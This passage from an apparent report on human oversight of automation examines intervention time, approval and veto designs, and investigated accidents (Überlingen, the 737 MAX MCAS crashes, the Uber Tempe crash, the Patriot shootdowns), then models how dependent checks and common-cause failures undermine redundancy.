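Liu and Li (2014), in *Human Error Data Collection and Comparison with Predictions by SPAR-H*, used a simplified computer simulation to vary time, time pressure, experience and task complexity. People made fewer errors when they had more time, as SPAR-H assumes, but they made more errors than it predicted across the combinations of conditions. The task was simpler than control-room work, so the gap between observed and predicted errors may be different for licensed crews. The finding that more time reduces errors is fairly secure, but the exact error probabilities remain uncertain.

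The NRC has since developed another method, IDHEAS, which includes a model of uncertainty in time. The NRC asked Idaho National Laboratory to review earlier studies for data on performance and errors in fully digital control rooms, to update the numbers in a version of IDHEAS.

The second emergency at Halden shows that people can struggle to intervene even when the time condition is met. The steam generators had lost their water supply, and the crew had to start an emergency form of cooling before the generators boiled dry. In the harder version, two of the three generators gave false level readings. The researchers judged that a crew who recognised the signal to start had enough time. The task was hard because the false readings hid that signal, and some crews were too absorbed in restoring the water supply to stop and question the levels. The crews at Three Mile Island also had time but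 misunderstood the plant's condition.

One step in the written procedure also lowered the pressure in the generators, which made them run dry sooner. A crew's own actions can therefore reduce the time it has. Every crew that missed this first deadline still started the cooling before the core would have been damaged, because the accident progressed slowly.

### Approval and veto in experiments

In "management by consent", the machine waits for a person's approval before acting, while in "management by exception" it acts unless the person vetoes it. These correspond roughly to levels 5 and 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

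In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) tested approval with 30 Boeing 757 pilots. Each pilot flew eight simulated descents while responding to air traffic control instructions. Every descent contained a different conflict, in which either the instruction itself had incompatible goals or the aircraft's automation was about to carry it out inappropriately.

In Olson and Sarter's experiment, pilots often missed the conflict, especially under time pressure, and let the automation go ahead. They did worse when the problem lay in how the automation would carry out the instruction, and worst when it did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter attribute this to poor feedback and to the pilots' difficulty in predicting the automation's behaviour. The pilots were free to refuse, but they first had to work out what the automation would do next, which is part of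 diagnosis and takes time. Since every flight contained a conflict, the experiment doesn't show how pilots would perform when conflicts are rare.

In *Automation management strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, most preferred management by consent, in which the automation asks before it acts, and they most often gave control as the reason. Their preference shifted towards management by exception, in which the automation acts unless the pilot objects, when time was short, the workload was high, or the task was less critical. This shift makes sense for minor tasks, but for critical ones it means that pilots may be least willing to review an action when they are also least able to review it well. Of those surveyed, 78.2% said automation had surprised them before.

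In *Human Interaction with Levels of Automation and Decision-Aid Fidelity*, Heath Ruff, S. Narayanan and Mark Draper (2002) compared approval and veto. Twelve people searched for targets with one, two or four simulated drones. They worked by hand, approved the computer's proposals, or let the computer act unless they objected. The computer's advice was always correct for half the participants and correct 95% of the time for the other half, but nobody knew this in advance. Participants performed clearly better with approval than with manual control or veto. With 12 participants the result is only suggestive, but it does show that asking for approval need not slow the work enough to hurt performance.

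The time allowed for a veto can be far shorter than a review takes. Mary Cummings (2006) wrote in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that operators of the US Army's Patriot air-defence missiles had only ten seconds to veto the computer's solution. Ten seconds may be enough to press a button, but an operator who doubts the computer's identification of an aircraft would also have to find and judge other evidence.

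### How quickly drivers take over

Many measurements of how long people need to intervene come from automated driving, because some cars drive themselves but signal the driver to take over in situations they cannot handle. Takeover time is the time from that signal to the driver's first deliberate use of the controls.

In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton had 26 people drive at 70 miles per hour on a simulated motorway. The car prompted them to resume control when there was no emergency, and in some trials they were reading when prompted. Drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, and their times were longer and varied more when they had been reading. At 70 miles per hour, a car covers about 60 metres in the shortest of these times and about 800 metres in the longest.

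*Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving*, a meta-analysis of 129 studies by Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues (2019), found that drivers took over faster on average in more urgent situations and more slowly when they were holding a device such as a phone. They were also faster when they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment. Many laboratory results may therefore underestimate the time needed by a driver who has gone months without a takeover request.

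In *"Take Over!" How Long Does It Take to Get the Driver Back into the Loop?*, Christian Gold and colleagues (2013) gave drivers either five or seven seconds' warning before they reached an obstacle. Drivers with five seconds decided sooner, but their decisions were generally worse. The time people need therefore depends partly on how good their response has to be. Measuring how soon they touch the wheel leaves out much of the time they need to understand the traffic around them, so designers who rely on that measurement will overestimate how safe the handover is.

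Comparing the time people need with the time they have also requires a realistic estimate of how they behave when an alarm surprises them, an issue that became widely known through the Boeing 737 MAX.

### Letting the machine act first

If people can't meet the time condition, designers can automate the first response to give them longer to think about the second. The nuclear industry has done this for decades. Boring and Blackman mention a general "30-minute rule" for how long control room operators should have before they need to act. Germany's standard for reactor protection systems requires automatic systems to handle the first 30 minutes of an accident without relying on manual protective action. Other countries and older plants use different periods and allow exceptions.

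The rule applies to the plant's design and safety analysis. Operators may still do something useful in the tenth minute, but analysts may not count on it, so the plant has to remain safe even if the operators do nothing. Automatic shutdown and cooling raise the available time for the first human action to at least 30 minutes.

In SPAR-H, the estimated chance of error falls from 0.1 to 0.001 if automation extends the time a crew has for a diagnosis from 20 minutes to an hour. Some newer reactors give operators much more time. Westinghouse designed the AP1000 to keep its core cool for 72 hours after an accident without operator action or external power, using gravity, natural circulation and stored water.

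Even when automation acts first, people need to understand why it acted. At Three Mile Island, the injection pumps started automatically, and the crew mistakenly cut back their flow. A 30-minute rule guarantees that nobody needs to intervene early, but it doesn't stop people from doing so.

The automatic action also has to be right for the situation. Horowitz and colleagues point out that rule-based automation often improves reliability in predictable settings but performs poorly in new ones, because it can only follow the rules its designers gave it. This kind of automation is well suited to shutting down a reactor, where a false alarm mostly means lost electricity, but not to launching a missile, which is irreversible and could start a war. The case for letting the machine act first is therefore strongest when its action leaves people with more choices than they would otherwise have.

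### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board, many of them children. Both aircraft carried a working Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). When two equipped aircraft come too close, their TCAS units coordinate to issue opposite instructions, one to climb and the other to descend.

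The German Federal Bureau of Aircraft Accident Investigation reconstructed the sequence in its 2004 report.

| Time before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 seconds | TCAS warns both crews of nearby traffic |
| 43 seconds | The controller in Zurich tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 seconds | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 seconds | The controller repeats the instruction to descend |
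| 13 seconds | The Boeing's crew begin to report their TCAS descent, but the controller does not take it in |
| 8 seconds | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |

The Tupolev's crew had begun to descend before TCAS told them to climb. The copilot pointed out the contradiction, but another pilot answered that the controller was guiding them down. The Boeing's crew followed their TCAS instruction to descend, so both aircraft descended into each other's path.

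The controller was working alone at two workstations while a colleague rested, and was also guiding a delayed flight to another airport. Technicians had taken part of the radar system out of service, so he had no visual warning of the conflict. He noticed it too late to keep the aircraft the required distance apart, and had less than a minute to correct it. TCAS had also begun giving advice, which does not need a controller's approval, and he could not see what that advice was.

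Either TCAS or the controller alone would probably have prevented the collision. If both crews had followed TCAS, one would have climbed and the other descended. If neither had used TCAS, the Tupolev would have descended while the Boeing stayed level. The danger came from using both without a clear rule for which took priority. The investigators found that the international rules and the operators' manuals were incomplete and partly contradictory on this point. The Tupolev's manual treated the controller's instructions as the most important means of avoiding a collision and TCAS as an addition.

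The same conflict had already occurred over Japan in January 2001. A controller confused two Japan Airlines flights and told the wrong one to descend. Its crew obeyed despite a TCAS instruction to climb. The aircraft narrowly missed each other, but the evasive manoeuvre injured about 100 people. After Überlingen, the International Civil Aviation Organization made it clear that pilots must follow TCAS even when a controller contradicts it.

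### When a human step adds danger

Suppose an automatic action is right with probability *q*. If it is wrong, a person corrects it in time with probability *h*, and if it is right, the person spoils it with probability *s*. When both kinds of failure do equal harm, letting the person override the machine makes the system safer only if

(1 − *q*)*h* > *qs*.

When the machine is right 99% of the time, a human override prevents more accidents than it causes only if the person is more than 99 times as likely to correct a wrong action as to spoil a right one. This is achievable with plenty of time. For example, someone who corrects 90% of the wrong actions and spoils 0.1% of the right ones has a ratio of 900. If severe time pressure changes those figures to 20% and 1%, the ratio falls to 20, and the override causes more accidents than it prevents.

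These numbers are illustrative, and the two kinds of failure are seldom equally harmful. If a wrong automatic action could kill hundreds of people and a wrong veto would only cause a delay, a person who rarely helps could still be worth including. But as the available time falls below the required time, *h* approaches zero, while *s* may stay the same or rise. The person then offers almost no protection and can still interfere with a correct action.

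Making the machine wait for approval uses up the time in which the automatic action could have worked. TCAS depends on a fast human response, since its designers assume that pilots start to follow the first advice within about five seconds. Airbus later introduced an autopilot function that can fly the TCAS manoeuvre itself, which removes most of that delay.

Controllers are still necessary, because TCAS is a last resort for conflicts that they should have resolved minutes earlier. On the night of the collision, a controller in Karlsruhe, Germany, received a warning about the two aircraft roughly two minutes before impact. He tried repeatedly to telephone Zurich, but the main line was out of service for maintenance and he could not get through.

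## Accidents in which automation acted before people could correct it

At Überlingen, TCAS gave advice that would have kept the aircraft apart, and a person contradicted it. The opposite problem arises when the automation is wrong and people have to correct it. Official investigators examined this problem in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the death of a pedestrian struck by an Uber test car, and two shootdowns of friendly aircraft by American Patriot missile batteries.

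### How MCAS controlled the 737 MAX

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s. They tend to push the nose up at a high angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which lowers the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail. Pilots can also move, or "trim", it with switches on their control wheels.

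The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) took part in both crash investigations. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes how the original MCAS worked:

1. MCAS could act when the pilots were flying by hand with the wing flaps fully retracted.
2. It took the angle of attack from one sensor, although the aircraft had two.
3. When the reading passed a threshold, it moved the stabiliser to push the nose down.
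4. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with their trim switches.
5. If the reading was still too high five seconds later, MCAS moved the stabiliser again.

A pilot could therefore override any single movement, but MCAS could act again five seconds later. To stop MCAS for the rest of the flight, the crew had to flip two cutout switches, which disconnected the electric trim and left them to adjust the stabiliser by hand. There was no checkpoint between the sensor and the stabiliser. Software that compared the two sensors could have provided one, because their readings differed widely on both accident flights.

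### What the crews faced

Lion Air flight 610 left Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with its left sensor reading about 20 degrees higher than its right. The captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and his speed and altitude readings disagreed with the first officer's. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The crew corrected this, but MCAS did it again about five seconds later. The crew then extended the flaps, which kept MCAS inactive for almost two minutes, but it resumed after they retracted them. MCAS acted more than 20 times in the next six minutes. The pilots countered these movements until the last few, which they countered only in part. All 189 people on board died.

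The crew had about eight minutes between the first stabiliser movement and the crash. Another crew had handled the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight. After the stabiliser had moved several times, those pilots noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself, and the captain used the cutout switches to turn off the electric trim. When he turned it back on, the problem returned almost at once, so he cut it out again and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight. After landing, he told an engineer about three alerts, none of which were about the stabiliser.

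On 10 March 2019, shortly after Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa, the reading from its left angle-of-attack sensor jumped to 74.5 degrees, about 59 degrees above the right. The automated system MCAS lowered the nose for nine seconds. The captain partly corrected this, but MCAS acted again five seconds after he finished. He countered the second movement too, and the pilots discussed the cutout switches. The flight data suggest that they then used the switches.

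The Ethiopian crew cut out the electric trim after fewer MCAS movements than the Lion Air crew who survived. This prevented further movements but did not undo the earlier ones, so the stabiliser was still out of position and the crew had to keep pulling on the control column to stay level. Two brief nose-up trim movements about half a minute before the crash suggest that the crew had turned the electric trim back on. Five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died.

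### What Boeing had assumed

Before the aircraft entered service, Boeing had to rate the danger of MCAS moving the stabiliser when it shouldn't. Pilots tested this in a simulator, where they saw the trim wheel turn and the nose drop, and felt the force on the control column increase. Boeing did not simulate a false sensor reading, which would also have made the column shake and set off the speed and altitude alerts. Boeing rated the hazard as "major", two categories below "catastrophic". In 2016 it extended MCAS to lower speeds, repeated the simulator assessment and kept the rating.

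| What Boeing assumed | What happened on the flights |
|---|---|
| Pilots readily recognise an unwanted stabiliser movement | The false reading produced several other warnings at the same time |
| Pilots immediately trim the aircraft to remove the extra force | The Lion Air crew did so repeatedly, but MCAS kept acting; the Ethiopian captain's first correction was only partial |
| Pilots treat continued movement as a runaway stabiliser and use the cutout switches | Neither accident crew did this at the first movement |
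| Countering the failure takes no exceptional skill or strength | The Ethiopian pilots had to keep pulling to hold the aircraft level |

Boeing's estimate of the time pilots would need to respond thus included almost no time for diagnosis. The NTSB concluded that the company had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect the pilots. It saw a similarity to the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 whose crew could not quickly connect a series of failure messages with their cause.

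Guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, allowed manufacturers to assume a correct pilot response but gave them no clear direction about multiple alerts. The NTSB therefore worried that other aircraft might have the same weakness. It recommended that the FAA:

- require Boeing and other manufacturers to reassess such assumptions with every alert that might accompany a failure,
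- develop validated methods for testing assumptions about pilots, and
- require displays that direct a crew to the most urgent action.

A 2002 joint study by the FAA and industry found that no method existed for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design.

### How much coupling explains in the MAX crashes

Indonesian investigators attributed the Lion Air crash to several factors besides MCAS. Their final report lists nine contributing factors and treats Boeing as the catalyst, according to *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019). AVweb's *Lion Air* (2019) includes lapses in training, poor cooperation in the cockpit and inadequate maintenance among the causes. According to Malaysiakini, the investigators found that Xtra Aerospace, a Florida repair company, had miscalibrated the sensor, and that Lion Air's staff had probably not tested it during installation. Xtra disagreed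 with the FAA's findings against it.

Maintenance explains why the Lion Air sensor was wrong, but not why one wrong sensor could bring down an aircraft. The design is the more convincing common explanation, because the Ethiopian crash less than five months later involved a different aircraft, a different airline and a separate faulty reading.

Training is harder to assess. According to the Associated Press' *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* (2019), the Indonesian investigators found that nobody had told the pilots how to respond quickly to an MCAS malfunction. In November 2018 the FAA issued instructions that described the effects of a false reading and told pilots to leave the switches in the cutout position. The Ethiopian crash four months later showed that written instructions were not enough. The earlier Lion Air crew's success shows that a crew's response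 could still affect the outcome. The NTSB stressed that its recommendations did not analyse the accident pilots' actions, so they cannot be used to judge the crews.

Tight coupling explains how a false reading moved the stabiliser without any check and why each of the pilots' corrections lasted only five seconds. It does not explain why eight minutes were not enough for the Lion Air crew. Interactive complexity was probably a bigger factor there, because the false reading that triggered MCAS also set off alerts that obscured the cause.

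Boeing has since changed MCAS so that it activates only if both sensors agree and acts only once in response to a false reading. It also limited how far MCAS can move the stabiliser, so pilots can always overcome it with the control column. Comparing the sensors adds an automatic checkpoint, and the single activation keeps MCAS from repeatedly overriding a pilot's correction. Boeing also revised its manuals and pilot training, and the FAA allowed the aircraft to fly again in November 2020.

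Other aviation accidents appear to follow a similar pattern. *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* (Woods, 2025) summarises Rayo and colleagues' reanalysis of eighteen aviation incidents and accidents. According to this summary, automated systems can counteract a crew's attempts to recover, and a malfunction can speed up events while too many alerts hide the information needed to diagnose it. Crews also play a central part in resolving such malfunctions by changing which automated systems are active. These cases can reveal such mechanisms, but not how often automation prevents an accident.

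### From detection to impact in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 45 miles per hour. One operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise it and take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* reconstructs what the driving system detected and did, and the NTSB's final accident report describes what the operator was doing.

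| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 seconds | The operator looks down |
| 5.6 seconds | Radar detects the woman, and the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 seconds | The classification alternates between unknown object and vehicle |
| 2.6 seconds | The system classifies her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 seconds | It registers an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around it |
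| 1.2 seconds | It registers a bicycle directly in the car's path, recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second |
| About 1 second | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 seconds | The system sounds an alert and plans to slow the car gradually |
| 0.02 seconds | The operator begins to steer left |

The car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour. The operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

The system detected the woman more than five seconds before impact but did not correctly predict her path. Whenever it changed its classification of her, it discarded her previous positions and started again. It treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that vehicles and bicycles would generally travel along their lanes. Its designers had also not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Most of the available time had therefore passed before the system identified any danger.

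### Why the one-second delay was not a checkpoint

Uber defined an emergency as a situation that called for braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (about 0.7 g), or for braking force to build up faster than a set limit. The system then waited one second before acting, to give itself time to verify the hazard and look for another path, or the operator time to take over. If the danger remained, the system braked hard only if it could still avoid the collision within its limits. If it could not, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently, rather than braking hard to make the impact less severe.

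Uber included the delay because experimental systems often detect hazards that do not exist, and sudden braking can itself cause a crash. Other vehicles had rear-ended Uber's self-driving test cars 25 times in the previous 18 months, although these collisions may not have involved false alarms.

A delay can create a checkpoint if the dangerous action waits while someone examines it, as when a pharmacist holds an order. In the Tempe crash, Uber's system delayed the braking instead, and the car travelled about 19 metres during that one-second delay.

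The system also did not alert the operator when the delay began, but only 0.2 seconds before impact. That was too late for a person to respond, since even the fastest driver in Eriksson and Stanton's simulator study needed 1.9 seconds. A safe design would have braked hard by default if the operator did nothing during the delay, but this system did not.

Removing the delay would not have been enough to prevent the collision. A rough calculation from the NTSB's figures, assuming that the brakes responded instantly, suggests that immediate braking would have reduced the impact speed from 39 miles per hour to about 33 within the system's original limits, or to about 22 with the faster build-up of braking that Uber later allowed. The late recognition of the danger and the limits on braking therefore mattered as well as the one-second delay.

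The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians, but Uber disabled both whenever its system was driving. The two companies considered the systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo's simulations suggested that its standard equipment might have prevented the collision or made it less severe. When Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the crash with a dummy, a standard version of the car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

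### The operator and the company

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone. She was streaming a television show and had looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to detect the pedestrian and begin to respond, probably enough to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. The time condition was therefore met for an attentive person, though with little room for delay.

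But the investigators also found that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures, and that Uber had not taken effective measures against this. About five months before the crash, the company had gone from two operators per test car to one. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the footage. Uber had no safety division, dedicated safety manager or corporate safety plan. The NTSB listed inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and a lack of measures against inattention as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and insufficient oversight by Arizona's transportation department.

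Tight coupling explains why nobody could prevent the crash in the last 1.2 seconds. It explains much less about the preceding four seconds, when an attentive operator could still have acted, or about the months in which Uber removed safeguards. Uber had given up both a second operator and Volvo's own braking system, either of which could have acted independently of Uber's software. Safety culture therefore better explains why the car depended on one distracted person, while the technical design explains why it gave that person no useful warning.

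When Uber resumed road tests in December 2018, it had made several changes:

- Volvo's warning and emergency braking stayed active, with Uber's radars on a different frequency.
- Uber's system no longer suppressed braking in an emergency, and it would brake hard to reduce the severity of a crash.
- The software kept an object's previous positions when its classification changed, and allowed for pedestrians away from crosswalks.
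- Two operators rode in each car, and a camera system alerted the driver and a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds.

Uber reran the sensor data through its new software and reported that the car would have begun controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Uber ran this test itself, on a crash its engineers had studied, so the result is weak evidence of how the software would handle unfamiliar situations. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms after removing the delay, but it was then testing at no more than 25 miles per hour.

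### The Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members, and later a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. The public record is less complete than for the MAX or Tempe accidents. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, published only a summary of its classified review and noted that it often had too little data to establish the exact causes.

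The Patriot's radar follows an object, and its software classifies the object by comparing its flight with criteria for different threats. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* reports that a battery identified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, while the aircraft was returning to its base in Kuwait. The junior defence minister Ivor Caplin (2004) told Parliament that the battery was following its self-defence rules when it fired on the Tornado. The other aircraft met the criteria for a ballistic missile.

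The Patriot also sends a coded radio signal to check whether an aircraft is friendly. The Tornado didn't reply correctly. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the British inquiry suspected the aircraft's identification equipment had lost power, although it appeared to the crew to be working.

The Patriot's computers displayed their conclusions as icons on a screen at the control station, according to MIT Technology Review. The operators therefore saw a classification instead of the aircraft itself, and they had only the ten-second veto window that Cummings described. The battery that shot down the Tornado was operating in "autonomous" mode, which means that it still had human operators but was working apart from the wider air-defence network. It did not have its normal communications, so the crew was less able to get an independent check on the track.

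FlightGlobal says the operators shot down the Tornado after the false classification, while the Defense Science Board describes the Patriot's operating protocol as "largely automatic". Whether the operators approved the launch or failed to veto it matters less here than usual, because either way they relied on the same classification and missing reply as the machine. The missing checkpoint was a person with separate information about the aircraft and enough time to use it.

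### Rare targets and false identifications

The Defense Science Board considered the Patriot's operating protocol suited to heavy missile attacks but poorly suited to this war. Patriots engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. At that ratio, even a very low error rate can mean that a substantial proportion of engagements are wrong.

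The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put friendly fire at 18% of Patriot engagements, which is consistent with two mistaken engagements and nine against enemy missiles. Measured against 41,000 sorties, two shootdowns amount to one per 20,500 flights. An operator about to engage a target needs the first rate. The second, considered alone, might lead someone to conclude that operators could safely trust the system.

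The same numbers strengthen the case for human intervention. There were nine correct engagements for every two wrong ones. If engaging wrongly and failing to engage a real threat did equal harm, an override would improve safety if operators were more than 4.5 times as likely to stop a wrong engagement as to block a correct one. But the harms could be very unequal, since a ballistic missile might carry a chemical warhead. Operators who know no more than the computer may also fall short of that ratio.

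### Explanations for the shootdowns and later changes

The British inquiry found several contributing factors, including the identification failure, overly wide criteria for classifying missiles, the rules of engagement, the firing doctrine and training. The Defense Science Board also criticised the US identification system, which was already known from training exercises to perform poorly, and found that Patriot and other air-defence systems shared too little information. Equipment failure is therefore an important but incomplete explanation, because a missing reply from a friendly aircraft was foreseeable.

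Training helps explain why a Patriot crew might accept a false classification even when it had time to question it. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of their skills in tracking aircraft had atrophied. The Defense Science Board found that the Army had also trained operators to trust the software.

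A fast missile creates tight coupling because it can destroy the battery if identification takes too long. But the Army applied a procedure designed for that threat to airspace full of friendly aircraft. Tight coupling explains why there was little time to decide and why the crews relied on automation. The decisions were wrong because of weak identification, poor communications and poor training. The public evidence does not show more exactly how much each factor contributed.

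The Defense Science Board recommended repairing the identification system, setting up safe return corridors for friendly aircraft and giving operators more oversight and control of major actions. It expected the added oversight and control to require new software, displays and training. The Army later reported changes to hardware, software and tactics. Safe corridors would loosen the coupling most directly, because operators would then have a reason to hold fire on an aircraft in a corridor even if its identification equipment had failed.

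## Why checks made close together tend to fail together

The Patriot operators could veto an engagement, but they relied on the same classification and the same lack of a radio reply as the computer did. A second check adds less protection the more it shares with the first, but the usual calculation assumes the two are independent.

Suppose a pharmacist misses 1 in 100 dangerous drug orders, and a nurse misses 1 in 100 dangerous orders before giving the dose. If the two checks are independent, together they miss

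0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001,

or 1 in 10,000. This is correct only if the nurse is no more likely to miss an order that the pharmacist has missed than any other dangerous order. But the orders that get past a pharmacist are not a random sample. Many of them probably look normal, and they may look normal to the nurse too.

### What independence requires

Independent checks need different information, people, methods and times. If the chart omits an allergy, a pharmacist and a nurse who both rely on the chart will miss it. A pharmacist who checks the same order twice may misunderstand it the same way both times, and two people who use the same dosing table will repeat its misprint. A nurse who checks the order a second after the pharmacist has no new test results or patient reactions to go on. Adding more checks does not help if they all use the same faulty source. On the 737 MAX, any check that used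 only MCAS's single sensor would have relied on the same faulty data as MCAS.

A rare shared fault can remove most of the benefit of a second check. Suppose that in 1 case in 200 the chart is wrong in a way that makes both the pharmacist and the nurse miss the error, and that in all other cases each independently misses about 1 error in 200. Each still misses about 1 in 100 overall. But the faulty chart accounts for about half of the pharmacist's misses, so the nurse will miss about half of those errors too. Together they miss about 1 in 200, fifty times as many as multiplying their individual miss rates would predict.

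In *Bayesian belief network-based HRA dependency analysis*, Cheng, Ramos and Mosleh (2026) distinguish this kind of shared cause from cases in which one failure makes the next task harder. For example, a crew that misdiagnoses a fault may face more alarms, more stress and less time when it tries to recover. Tight coupling makes this worse because a delay on one step leaves less time for the next.

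### The THERP formulas

Dependence is how much the failure of one check raises the chance that the next will fail. THERP, the older nuclear handbook method behind SPAR-H's time levels, has five levels of dependence, each with its own formula. In the table, *N* is the nurse's failure probability if the checks are independent, and the last column assumes that the pharmacist also misses 1 error in 100.

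| Dependence | Chance that the nurse fails after the pharmacist has failed | With *N* = 0.01 | Errors that both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *N* | 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Low | (1 + 19*N*)/20 | 0.06 | About 1 in 1,700 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*N*)/7 | 0.15 | About 1 in 660 |
| High | (1 + *N*)/2 | 0.505 | About 1 in 200 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1 in 100 |

Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, show that all five are versions of one formula:

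*P* = *a* + (1 − *a*)*N*

Here *a* is the degree of dependence, which is 0% for zero dependence, 5% for low, about 14% for moderate, 50% for high and 100% for complete. One way to read the formula is that the nurse always fails in a fraction *a* of the cases the pharmacist missed and performs as usual in the rest.

Making the nurse's check more accurate may achieve very little if it depends heavily on the pharmacist's. If better training cuts the nurse's own failure rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, two independent checks together miss a tenth as many errors as before. Under high dependence, the same training only lowers the nurse's chance of failing after the pharmacist has failed from 0.505 to 0.5005. The hospital would then gain much more by giving the nurse different information from what the pharmacist used.

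According to Yang and Park, THERP's developers assigned these percentages without a documented technical basis, and the 1983 handbook recommended revising them when data became available. Analysts have used them unchanged for more than forty years. The figure of 1 in 200 therefore illustrates how much dependence can matter, but nobody has measured it for a real pair of checks.

### How much closeness in time matters

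SPAR-H lists closeness in time as a factor that raises dependence, along with having the same crew, the same location and no new cues. *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H* (Whaley and Kelly, 2012) attributes this dependence to a mindset that carries over from one task to the next. People who have misunderstood a situation tend to keep making errors that fit their misunderstanding. Time between tasks can help because they forget some of what they had in mind and may return to the problem with a fresh view. Whaley and Kelly suggest that even a restroom break could be enough.

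Whether checks fail together also depends on the kind of error. If a pharmacist understands an order but skips a line, the next check is no more likely to fail. But if the pharmacist wrongly believes that the patient is an adult, later decisions based on that belief will probably be wrong too.

Whaley and Kelly consider the quality of information more important than the time between checks. Checks made close together are not always dependent, and a long interval does not guarantee independence, because different crews can share an organisation's assumptions for years. A new reading or a colleague's question can break the dependence, provided that people don't explain it away.

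Whaley and Kelly also warn against assuming dependence too readily. THERP applied it to small steps such as pressing buttons and turning switches, where dependence is the norm, while SPAR-H applies it to whole tasks, where they expect it to be uncommon. Blackman and Boring likewise argue in *Assessing Dependency in SPAR-H* that analysts should not expect to apply it often. Two checks of the same drug order are probably dependent, however, because both people are examining the same thing and often comparing it with the same chart.

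There is little evidence on how strong the effect of time is. Kim and colleagues (2022) describe theoretical and empirical support for dependence between human failures as scarce. Yang and Park estimated dependence from an experiment in which students used a simplified simulator to raise a reactor from 2% to 50% power. Their estimates for eight pairs of actions ranged from about 20% to 100%. Each estimate came from only 12 to 16 trials, and one of the 100% estimates reflects a single student who failed both actions. Every pair had at least one student who failed both actions, so the estimates may be too high.

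Dependence in this experiment was about 26 percentage points lower when the two actions were in different areas of the display, after allowing for five other factors. This fits the idea that sharing a source of information makes people fail together. But closeness in time was not one of the six factors, and the students were performing their own successive actions, not checking someone else's.

In the Halden simulator study, the crews that started emergency cooling late had had longer to think, but they had also seen water-level readings stay suspiciously flat. Either the extra time or the new information may have helped them eventually succeed, and the study can't separate the two effects. It is reasonable to treat checks made close together as suspect, mainly because little new information can arrive between them. The data don't support a specific estimate of how much less reliable a check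 becomes with each minute cut from the gap.

### Common-cause failure in equipment

Backup equipment can fail together for similar reasons. In a common-cause failure, several safeguards fail for one shared reason, such as a design fault or a maintenance mistake that a technician repeats on every unit. If analysts know that safeguards share a component, such as a power supply that feeds two pumps, they can include its failure in the calculation for each one. They use statistical models for shared causes that they cannot list individually.

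The simplest of these is the beta-factor model. Let *Q* be the chance that a pump fails to start when needed, and let *β* be the fraction of its failures that have a shared cause and disable the backup pump as well. Then

*P*(both fail) = *βQ* + ((1 − *β*)*Q*)².

Suppose each of two pumps fails 1 time in 100, and 1 failure in 10 has a shared cause that disables both. The chance that both fail is 0.001 from shared causes plus 0.000081 from independent failures, or about 1 in 900. If all failures were independent, it would be 1 in 10,000. Shared causes account for more than 90% of the risk that both pumps fail.

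Adding a third identical pump would reduce the risk only to about 1 in 1,000, because the model assumes that a shared cause disables all of them. Reducing *β* would lower the risk more. If using different technicians for the two pumps halved *β* to 0.05, the chance that both fail would drop to about 1 in 1,700. In more elaborate models, a shared cause can disable some units and spare others, which matters for larger groups.

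### The UK flight-planning failure of 2023

On 28 August 2023, a single flight plan stopped both the main and backup computers that NATS, the UK's main provider of air traffic services, used to process the country's flight plans. According to the Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), the plan was for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris and complied with international rules.

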